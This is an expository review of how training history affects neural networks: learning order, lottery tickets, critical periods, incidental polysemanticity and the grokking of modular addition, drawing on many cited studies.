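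Zhang and colleagues analysed the full dynamics only for two-layer networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that, along the best direction for a deep ReLU network's first escape from near-zero weights, one pattern dominates the weights of the deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, it is at least twice as strong as any other. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), whether deep networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training was still an open problem.

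### The same function in either order

In the linear network, the order of learning does not affect the final function. Saxe and colleagues showed that every point where the gradient is zero, except the best solution, is a saddle, which gradient descent leaves after a slight disturbance. If an engineer withheld the strong mode from the data until the network had learned the weak one, the order would be reversed, but training on the full data would still end at the same input-output function.

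Limited capacity doesn't change this by itself. Suppose the network has only one hidden unit, so it can represent only one mode, and it learns the weak mode first. When the strong mode appears in the data, any trace of it in the weights grows until the unit switches to the strong mode.

Two networks that learn the same function can still end with different weights, because *a*² − *b*² stays constant throughout training. With *s* = 1, a run that starts with *a* = *b* ends with both at 1, while a run that starts with *a*² − *b*² = 3 ends with *a* at about 1.82 and *b* at about 0.55. The second network's hidden layer therefore represents the mode about 1.8 times as strongly. This difference comes from the starting weights, not from the order of learning.

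### What can make an early feature last

The two-cue network is also linear, but what it learned first had a permanent effect because its two cues always agree. Many functions therefore fit the data, and learning the first cue can leave no error to train the second. Saxe and colleagues instead assumed uncorrelated inputs, for which only one function fits best.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, built a more realistic version with images of handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position revealed the digit. They compared ordinary gradient descent on small batches (SGD) with Muon, an optimiser popular for training language models. Muon rescales each update so that all its modes are about equally large. In the linear network, a simplified Muon makes *a* and *b* grow at the same constant speed for every mode, so *ab* grows as *t*²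 and reaches *s* at time √*s*. The weak mode is complete at time 1 and the strong one at time 2, the reverse of the usual order.

When the digit and the pixel disagreed, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. But with a brighter pixel, SGD learned the pixel sooner, and Muon reached a higher peak accuracy than SGD on digits without the pixel, so Muon isn't always worse in this respect.

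In another experiment, the network had seven input sources and seven output destinations, connected by a shared hidden layer. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the correct output depended only on the number. Dragutinović and colleagues trained the network on 14 of the 49 possible routes from a source to a destination. The networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both fitted these 14 perfectly, but only the SGD network also gave correct outputs on the other 35.

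*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) had already explained why gradient descent finds the shared solution in tasks like this. The hidden layer is part of every trained route, while each source's own weights are part of only a few, so the hidden layer learns faster. Once it represents what the routes have in common, little error is left to train a separate solution for each route. This is good evidence that networks can fit the same training data and still generalise differently because of how they learned. It is weaker evidence about the order of learning, because changing the optimiser also changes other things.

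In a nonlinear network, the effects of early training can be permanent even when they leave the network fitting the data poorly. Boursier and Flammarion proved this in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) for a small data set and a ReLU network with very small starting weights. Early in training, the neurons turn towards the same direction, and training can't activate a new neuron afterwards. However wide the network is, it then computes only what a single neuron could, although two would be enough to fit the data. Because this network ends with a higher loss than one that fits the data, the result doesn't show that equally good networks can differ internally.

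The amount of data can also determine whether a network keeps relying on a simple feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the rule and the data together. Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but shortens the description of each example by a tenth of a bit. The complex rule then gives a shorter total description only when there are more than 10,000 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the order this theory predicts. If this holds more widely, we could predict which features a network ends up using without knowing the order in which it learned them.

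### An easy and a hard feature in one network

In the digit experiment, two features competed to predict one answer. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which no linear function can compute. The remaining inputs were noise. Across ten seeds, the trained networks computed both features perfectly on new examples.

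The researchers then used linear regression to measure how much of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations each feature explained. The easy feature explained more than 50 per cent and the hard one about 5 per cent, although the network needed both equally. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, most noticeably while the network was learning the hard one.

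Lampinen and colleagues tested how much of this gap was due to order by training some networks on the hard feature until they had learned it, and only then adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. Learning the easy feature first made little difference, since networks trained on both at once learn it first anyway.

Much of the remaining gap arises because a network can represent a hard feature in many ways. It might have separate units for several combinations of the four inputs, and only some of their activity would follow the odd-or-even answer. When the researchers also counted the variance explained by all 16 combinations, the gap vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first but stayed large in networks that had learned both features together. The order of learning therefore substantially affects how strongly a network represents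 the input combinations underlying a feature, even when it doesn't affect accuracy.

This is better evidence of a lasting effect than Mutlu's experiment, because it repeats each schedule over ten seeds and measures known features. The result also makes it more plausible that Mutlu's networks had the same features at different strengths. Lampinen and colleagues had earlier tested whether the network used these directions. By moving the activations along one feature's direction, they could flip the network's output for that feature without changing its output for the other.

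The pattern has exceptions. In one image task, ResNets (networks with shortcut connections between layers) represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. With moderate dropout (randomly silencing units during training) and the Adam optimiser, fully trained networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly. How common a feature is also matters. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, even though the networks learned both perfectly.

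### Methods that rank directions by variance

Researchers often simplify a layer's representation by keeping only the few principal components with the most variance. In one of the easy-and-hard networks, the top two components were enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. Someone who plotted only the top two would see two neat clusters and conclude that the network computes something very simple.

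Similarity scores have the same weakness. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained on both features with networks trained on only one. The two-feature networks looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. CKA has the same bias. If the easy feature has ten times as much variance as the hard one, a layer with both features has a CKA of 0.995 with a layer that has only the easy feature, but 0.10 with one that has only the hard feature.

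Sparse autoencoders may also miss low-variance features, because they are trained to minimise the squared error of their reconstructions, and these features contribute little to that error. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that are easiest to detect. Silencing or changing a feature can confirm that the network uses it, but researchers usually choose which features to change with the same variance-based tools, so they may never test the low-variance ones. Nor can they ignore variance altogether, since many low-variance directions are just noise. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full account of the network's behaviour, which would at least reveal that some of the behaviour remains unexplained. Such an account was easy to give here, with two known outputs, but is much harder to give for a language model.

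### The natural order in language models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes the *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis*, that language models acquire skills in much the same order, with simple skills before the ones that combine them. The curriculum is implicit because the order arises without anyone arranging the data. The researchers tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from four families trained on different data. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed 80 per cent.

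The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally tasks with several steps. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and the lowest was 0.64. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task came no earlier than either of its two components. In 19 it came before one of them, and in 3 before both. In a random order, the composite would come last only a third of the time.

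The agreement depends on how one defines learning. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score on it, the correlations fell substantially. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can come close to its own best score early without being good at the task. That is reasonable, but their main measure ties all the tasks a model never learned for last place, which probably raises the agreement between models that fail at the same tasks.

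The models' activations also partly reflected this order. For each task, the researchers averaged the activations at the point where the model starts its answer. Tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves, so they could predict a model's progress on a composite task from its progress on other tasks. The average *R*² (1 is a perfect prediction) ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models.

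If early skills shape later ones, models that learn in the same order should end up similar, but they could also end up similar if order has no effect. To find out whether order matters, researchers would have to change it.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a *crosscoder* to follow features instead of skills. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several sets of activations at once, in this case from 32 checkpoints of the same model. Each feature has one activation for a given input but a separate direction at every checkpoint, and its length indicates how strongly the feature is present there. The researchers checked this with linear probes, which detected a feature more accurately at checkpoints where its direction was longer.

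One study examined two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were already present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the models mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Around step 1,000, most features changed direction so sharply that their old and new directions were nearly perpendicular, and after that they turned only slowly.

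Most features in the smaller model persisted once formed, and were present at more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. That figure understates their persistence, because 11 of the checkpoints come before step 1,000. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at only 21 checkpoints, or 66 per cent. Such persistence would be expected if training were highly path dependent, but also if it always arrived at the same useful features.

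More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Another language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Particular types of feature showed a clearer order. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help to continue a repeated sequence mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues followed only one run of each model, so the exact timing could vary with the seed. Their crosscoder also minimises squared error, so it could miss features with little variance.

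Features can keep changing after a model's test scores stop improving. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to compare pairs and triplets of checkpoints. Early features included a detector for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". Later features responded to whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this shift continued after accuracy had levelled off. A timetable based on accuracy, like Liu and colleagues', would not show these later changes.

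## What is settled early in training: lottery tickets and critical periods

Most features in the Pythia models changed direction only slowly after an early stage of training. Research on image classifiers also suggests that early training has an outsized influence on the finished network. Some of the best-known evidence comes from attempts to make networks smaller.

### The lottery ticket procedure

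A trained network often has far more weights than it needs. Engineers can frequently delete 90 per cent of them and, after a little more training, recover the original accuracy. But a network that has so few connections from the start usually learns less well. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin introduced a procedure for finding small networks that do train well:

1. Save the network's random starting weights.
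2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete the fifth of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the other weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until few enough weights remain, then train the small network once more.

Deleting a weight means fixing it at zero, and the *mask* is the pattern of deleted and surviving weights. If each round deletes 20 per cent of the remaining weights, about 3.5 per cent (0.8¹⁵) are left after 15 rounds. The *lottery ticket hypothesis* is that a large network with random weights already contains a small subnetwork that can reach full accuracy when trained alone. Such a subnetwork is called a "winning ticket" because its starting weights happened to be good.

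The procedure works on small networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, cut a digit classifier to 3.5 per cent of its weights and got 98.2 per cent accuracy, against 98.3 for the full network. A random mask of the same size gave 96.7 per cent, and the mask found by pruning gave 97.5 with new random starting weights, so both the mask and the starting weights matter.

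The procedure fails on larger networks. ResNet-20, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy when cut to 16.8 per cent of its weights, and random masks did just as well. Frankle and colleagues fixed this by training the network briefly before saving its weights in step 1, so that step 4 reset the remaining weights to an early checkpoint instead of their initial random values. This is called *rewinding*.

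### Why larger networks need an early checkpoint

To find out what changes in that short stretch of training, Frankle and colleagues forked runs at different steps and trained the two copies from each fork with different image orders and different random crops and flips. At the end of training, they measured the barrier between the copies using the error rate instead of the loss. They called a network *stable* at a given step if copies forked there ended with a barrier below 2 percentage points.

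The digit classifier was stable from the start. In all the larger networks, copies forked at the start ended up so far apart that some mixture of their weights did no better than random guessing. But these networks became stable later, usually well before the middle of training.

| Network | Full network stable after | Pruned network stable after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 3% of training | 0.8% |
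| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 16% | 3.5% |

Copies forked later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain this result. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers therefore trained every pair of copies for a full-length run after the fork, and the barriers did not change.

Heavily pruned networks reached full accuracy only if they were stable at the point the researchers rewound them to. A lower learning rate, or one that rose gradually at the start, made the pruned CIFAR-10 networks stable from the beginning, and then the original procedure worked on them too. A plausible explanation is that the mask suits the low-loss region that one particular run reached. If the retrained network ends up in another region, it may lack the connections it needs there. The evidence for this is that stability and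 success matched closely across several networks, which doesn't prove that one causes the other.

Stability means only that the remaining randomness in training will not move the network to a different low-loss region. A network 3 per cent of the way through training still has most of its learning to do, and the two-cue network shows that solutions with no barrier between them can rely on different cues.

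### The butterfly effect

Frankle and colleagues' copies received different noise at every step after the fork, so the experiment could not show how small a disturbance could separate them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a ResNet-20 partway through training, changed the weights of one copy slightly, and removed the noise by giving both copies the same images in the same order.

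At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier between the finished networks. After only 0.5 per cent of training, the same small changes had much less effect, and after half of training, changes had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's didn't lower the barriers, so the copies probably hadn't learned the same solution with the neurons in a different order. Measured with a version of CKA, the last block's activations also differed more when the change was earlier or larger, and they differed somewhat even between copies with no barrier.

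In forked-run experiments, the reshuffled third copy is most necessary at the very start of training, when interventions look most powerful. Almost any alteration at that stage is likely to produce a barrier.

Training settings change this sensitivity but do not remove it. Wider, shallower networks and a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises) made training more stable, while weight decay made it less stable. Bali and colleagues found that weight decay makes attention heads more alike across seeds. The two studies used different networks and measures, but together they suggest that weight decay can make representations more similar without bringing the weights into the same region.

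More training does not always increase stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of BERT, an early language model from Google, on several language tasks. On two of them, the checkpoint with the most pretraining (2 million steps) had the largest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent open model, on mathematics problems. Changing the task can therefore make the outcome sensitive to small disturbances again.

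### Do pruned networks keep the same features?

A winning ticket matches the full network's accuracy, but it could use different features to do so. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, checked this by repeatedly pruning ResNet-50, rewinding it to an early checkpoint and retraining it. They used *network dissection*, which compares the image areas where a unit is most active with areas that people have labelled as, for example, "sky" or "dog". They counted a unit as interpretable if the two areas overlapped by more than 5 per cent of their combined area. This threshold is low, and a unit that meets it may also respond to other things.

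In three networks with different seeds, the number of interpretable units among the 2,048 examined stayed about the same as weights were removed, until only 16.8 per cent remained. Below that, it declined along with accuracy. Removing unnecessary weights therefore did not make the units easier to interpret.

Many units also kept their roles. After the researchers pruned 89 per cent of the weights, nearly 80 per cent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 per cent of those responded to the same concept as before. Roughly 55 per cent of the originally interpretable units therefore kept their concept. If two networks had unrelated starting weights, there would be no reason to expect units in the same position to learn the same concept.

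The mask comes from fully trained networks, so it carries information from the end of training, and the result doesn't show that the early checkpoint had already determined what these units would become. To separate the checkpoint's effect from the mask's, one would have to retrain the unpruned network from the same checkpoint with different noise and count how many units kept their concepts.

The mask can produce some useful features before any retraining. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) found that some neurons in a pruned image classifier already responded to recognisable concepts when the surviving weights had just been reset to their random starting values. Masks from networks that have already generalised can also shorten the delay before generalisation in grokking.

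*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) examines what a mask preserves in a network small enough to read directly. The network had to output yes if all four inputs in any one of several groups were on. A neuron can detect a group by giving its four inputs positive weights, and other sign patterns can count as evidence against it. In one run, applying the final mask to the random starting weights gave 85.6 per cent accuracy without further training, compared with 97.8 per cent for the full network after training.

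In a harder version of the task, they compared ticket masks with random masks that also kept half of the first layer's weights. Under both kinds of mask, about 37 per cent of all possible positions started with at most one wrong sign, but the ticket masks differed in where these positions were. Of the positions that held a useful pattern after training, 69 per cent had started with at most one wrong sign under a ticket mask, compared with 55 per cent under a random one. When the researchers rewound the weights to the tenth epoch (pass through the training data), the figure for tickets rose to 79 per cent.

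After training, networks with ticket masks had 53 per cent of the full network's patterns on the same neurons, compared with 20 per cent for random masks. Other patterns reappeared on different neurons. In this toy network, a ticket therefore preserves a partly formed set of features, but not exactly which neuron carries each feature. Bebchuk and Shavit warn against assuming that this holds in larger networks. Even in their network, finding the mask took a full training run, so the existence of winning tickets does not mean that an observer could recognise the final features at the start.

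### When two features start on the same neuron

Chance at the start of training can also cause one neuron to represent two unrelated features. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) described another cause, *incidental polysemanticity*, which can occur even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

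Their model receives one of *n* features at a time, encodes it in *m* neurons and rebuilds it from their activations. Let *W*ᵢₖ be the weight between feature *i* and neuron *k*. The same weights encode and decode, and a penalty of strength *λ* on the activations favours using few neurons. Ignoring the other features and some constant factors, each non-zero weight changes in size according to

d|*W*ᵢₖ|/d*t* = (1 − *S*ᵢ)|*W*ᵢₖ| − *λ*

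where *S*ᵢ is the sum of the squares of feature *i*'s weights. A weight grows if it is larger than *λ*/(1 − *S*ᵢ) and shrinks if it is smaller. With *λ* = 0.01 and *S*ᵢ = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.02, so a weight of 0.03 grows while one of 0.01 disappears. As *S*ᵢ approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until only one neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron whose weight happened to be largest at the start.

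Two features have a 1 in *m* chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature makes the network report the other as well, and this error drives the weaker one off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the neuron's activation is +1 for one feature and −1 for the other. The output layer sets negative values to zero, so there is no error, and nothing pushes the features apart. Since opposite signs occur half the time, the expected number of shared neurons is about

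*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × 1/(2*m*) ≈ *n*²/(4*m*)

For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons, and still about 4 in one with 4,096. Experiments matched it well. A network with a shared neuron has the same loss as one that gives each feature its own neuron, so you can't tell from the final loss which one training produced.

The result depends on the features never occurring together. If they did, their contributions of +1 and −1 would cancel and the network would miss both, creating pressure to separate them. Most unrelated features rarely occur together in real data, so this pressure may be weak, but not necessarily zero. The model's shared neurons also use their positive and negative activations for different features. Cammarata counted these two "poles" separately, and so would classify such a neuron as two clean units.

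Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons' activations can have the same effect as the penalty. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they established the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

### A temporary blur with permanent effects

A kitten that cannot see properly through one eye during its first months may never develop normal vision in that eye, even if the eye later recovers. Biologists call such a stage a *critical period*. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers.

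One experiment first trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 images, made by shrinking the originals from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After a certain number of epochs, each network switched to the sharp originals for 160 more, so all the networks had the same amount of training on sharp images. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors as in a network that never saw blurred images. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the effect in another architecture, ResNet-18.

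Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for only 40 epochs, starting at different times. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, in the middle of the period of fastest learning, while blurring late in training did little or no harm. Networks with a constant learning rate had a critical period too, though it lasted longer, so a falling learning rate was not the only cause. When the rate did fall, it dropped by 3 per cent per epoch to about 5 per cent of its initial value after 100 epochs, and a network that first saw sharp images at that point could change only slowly.

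The lasting damage depends heavily on the type of disturbance. Turning the images upside down or scrambling the labels did none. Upside-down images have the same edges and textures as normal ones, and scrambled labels mainly require changes near the output, so the network can keep most of what it has learned. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns something false from blurred images, namely that there is no fine detail to use. This resembles the two-cue network, where an early solution left no error to train the other cue, except that here the early solution fits the later data less well.

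The blur experiment shows that later training on good data cannot always undo the effects of early training. It doesn't show that networks that perform equally well can differ internally, because the affected networks also perform worse.

### The rise and fall of Fisher information

To see what changes inside the network when the critical period ends, Achille and colleagues measured its *Fisher information*, which indicates how strongly small changes to the weights affect the predicted probabilities. They summed it over all the weights:

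tr(*F*) = average of ‖∇ log *p*(*y*|*x*)‖²

Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the network assigns to label *y* for image *x*, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The average is over the training images, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions.

Fisher information rose steeply early in training, then fell while accuracy was still slowly improving. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at nearly the same times. The researchers interpret the rise as the network forming connections and the fall as it discarding redundant ones, after which it can no longer reorganise itself.

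The fall in Fisher information could have a simpler cause: the network becomes more confident in its predictions. For example, a classifier with one weight *w*, one input that is always 1, and two classes gives the first class probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). Its Fisher information is *p*(1 − *p*), which falls by 97 per cent, from 0.25 at *w* = 0 to 0.007 at *w* = 5, even though the connection has become stronger. A fall in the total therefore doesn't establish that a network has discarded connections.

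Comparing layers is more convincing, because a general increase in confidence should affect each layer's *share* of the total much less. Without blur, the middle layers had the largest shares. When the blur lasted until epoch 100, the highest layers dominated, and they still did after the images became sharp. When the blur ended earlier, the shares shifted partway back towards the middle layers. Upside-down images did not change the distribution. These results suggest that the blur left some layers underdeveloped, though they do not show which features are missing.

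### Regularisation that matters only early

A penalty on large weights erased the two-cue network's history whenever it had enough time to act, but larger networks don't necessarily behave this way. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched weight decay on or off at different points in 200-epoch runs. Removing it after about epoch 100 did not reduce accuracy. Starting it only at epoch 50 raised the test error from 5 to 7 per cent, about the same as with no weight decay. Using it for only the first 50 epochs gave almost the full benefit.

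The late penalty did change the weights, but the new solutions were no better on new images. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that weight decay works by steering the network towards a good region early in training, rather than by changing which solution is best at the end. In the two-cue network, by contrast, the loss has no separate valleys, so the penalty leads to the same solution whenever it is applied.

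The experiment doesn't fully separate the timing of weight decay from its amount. At each step, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction proportional to the learning rate, which again fell by 3 per cent per epoch. The first 50 epochs therefore account for about 78 per cent of the total shrinkage, and the last 100 for less than 5 per cent. The results were similar when the learning rate fell in a few large steps, but that schedule also weakens late weight decay. A constant learning rate would have been a better test, but the networks did not converge with it.

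Data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, depended much less on timing. Applying it for 50 epochs helped about equally at any stage. Whether regularisation has a critical period therefore depends on its type.

Finding the end of a critical period in this way takes many complete training runs. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes detecting the end during a single run from an estimate of how well the network generalises. Engineers could then wait until the period is over before taking steps to save compute, such as removing training examples.

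### Critical periods in language

People generally find it harder to learn a second language after early childhood, but adults seldom lose their first language if they stop hearing it. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, found neither effect in ordinary text models. They could produce a critical period artificially by adding a penalty partway through training that made the model less able to change. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found no clear critical period either when they tested how well models that learn from unlabelled speech distinguish its sounds. Models that started the second language later tended to do better on it.

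A model can, however, keep traces of a first language it can no longer use. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. In one experiment, after a model was switched from German to French, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word soon fell to 25.9 per cent, close to the 25.4 per cent the researchers got with shuffled audio. Its final accuracy in French was 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for a model trained only on French.

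The two models were equally good at French but differed internally. The researchers measured which German recordings each model treated as similar. In its four lowest layers, the switched model remained closer to a German model than a French-only model was, and the difference stopped shrinking after about 15,000 further updates. The higher layers had almost no trace of German. Models switched from English to French had a similar trace, so part of it probably reflects what English and German have in common.

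Other tests isolated the effect of the specific first language. Linear probes identified that language's sounds more accurately in the lower and middle layers of models that had once learned it than in those of models that had started with a different language. The models that had once learned the language also relearned it 14 per cent faster than models that had never encountered it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the lowest layers with those of a model that had never learned the language.

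Plantinga and colleagues provide some of the best evidence so far that training history can leave a lasting trace in networks that perform equally well. They compared models trained on the same language with different seeds, used a control language, and linked the trace to a practical difference in relearning. However, they used only three seeds for most comparisons, and the trace is small. On average, it grew with exposure to the first language until about 5,000 to 6,700 updates, then slowly declined.

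Timing can affect text models as well. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) added a phase of abstract training data before, during or after ordinary language pretraining, then fine-tuned each model to answer questions. The abstract data helped most when it came first, less when it came in the middle and, on average, not at all when it came at the end. The last result is hard to interpret because a model that has just trained on abstract data may have lost some of its language skills. The comparison between the beginning and the middle is fairer because both models trained on ordinary text afterwards, although the one that saw the abstract data first got more of it.

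## Grokking: from memorising to a general algorithm

Networks that trained on blurred images for too long never fully recovered. But in grokking, a network replaces an early solution that already fits the training data perfectly. Power and colleagues first described this in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic. Researchers have since worked out exactly what some of these networks compute, so they can check which parts of a finished network depend on its training history.

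### A delayed jump in accuracy

The usual task is *modular addition*, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *P*. Clocks work this way with *P* = 12. If *P* = 7, then 5 + 4 gives 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers with *P* = 113, which gives 113², or 12,769, possible pairs of inputs. They used 30 per cent of these pairs for training and the rest for testing. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

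The networks soon answered every training pair correctly but got most test pairs wrong for thousands of epochs. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs. This happened with all five random seeds. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/*P*. The number *a* then sits at the angle *wa*. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the starting point, which has the same effect as taking the remainder. The network does this in four steps:

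1. The embedding (the table of weights that turns each input symbol into activations) supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the position of the sum:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute
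   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)
4. The network adds up these scores over a few frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

For the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *P*, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, which is higher than for any other answer.

Take *P* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4. With *k* = 1, the cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. Step 2 turns these into −0.22 and 0.97, which is the position of the number 2 on the circle. The scores for the seven possible answers are:

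| Answer | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at the other. Having several frequencies matters much more when *P* = 113, because with only one, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1.

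Few trained networks have been described as briefly and accurately as the one Nanda and colleagues studied most closely. It used five of the 56 possible frequencies. Removing any one of the five from its outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activations with that formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

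Other kinds of networks often learn a similar algorithm. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, also rely on a few frequencies. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings can produce a different mechanism, and that one-layer MLPs use all the frequencies while transformers use far fewer.

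### Three phases behind a flat accuracy curve

A *progress measure* is a quantity that changes smoothly before performance suddenly improves and is causally linked to that improvement. Nanda and colleagues used the finished network's five key frequencies to build two such measures. For the *restricted loss*, they kept only those frequencies in the outputs, to see how well the general algorithm worked on its own. For the *excluded loss*, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. If the network has only memorised these pairs, removing five frequencies should raise the loss only slightly.

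The measures divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is fitting the data without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, so the network increasingly depends on the general algorithm. The ordinary training and test losses hardly change.
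- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removes the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly drops.

The general circuit therefore forms well before test accuracy jumps. Until cleanup, the memorising circuit adds large, wrong scores for pairs outside the training set. Judged by accuracy alone, the checkpoints at epochs 2,000 and 9,000 look the same, although most of the final circuit forms between them.

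These measures are of limited use for predicting grokking. Researchers have to know the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read from the finished network, and even then they can't predict when the jump will come. The right measure also depends on the task. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a measure of how few frequencies dominate the weights worked well for modular addition, but multiplication needed one based on the balance between sines and cosines.

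### Why the general circuit replaces the memorising one

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the change to differences in the size of the weights each circuit needs. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. Once the network answers the training examples correctly, larger logits still lower the loss because they make the network more confident. But larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces larger logits from weights of the same total size. If two circuits both fit the training data, the network can reduce the combined loss and weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

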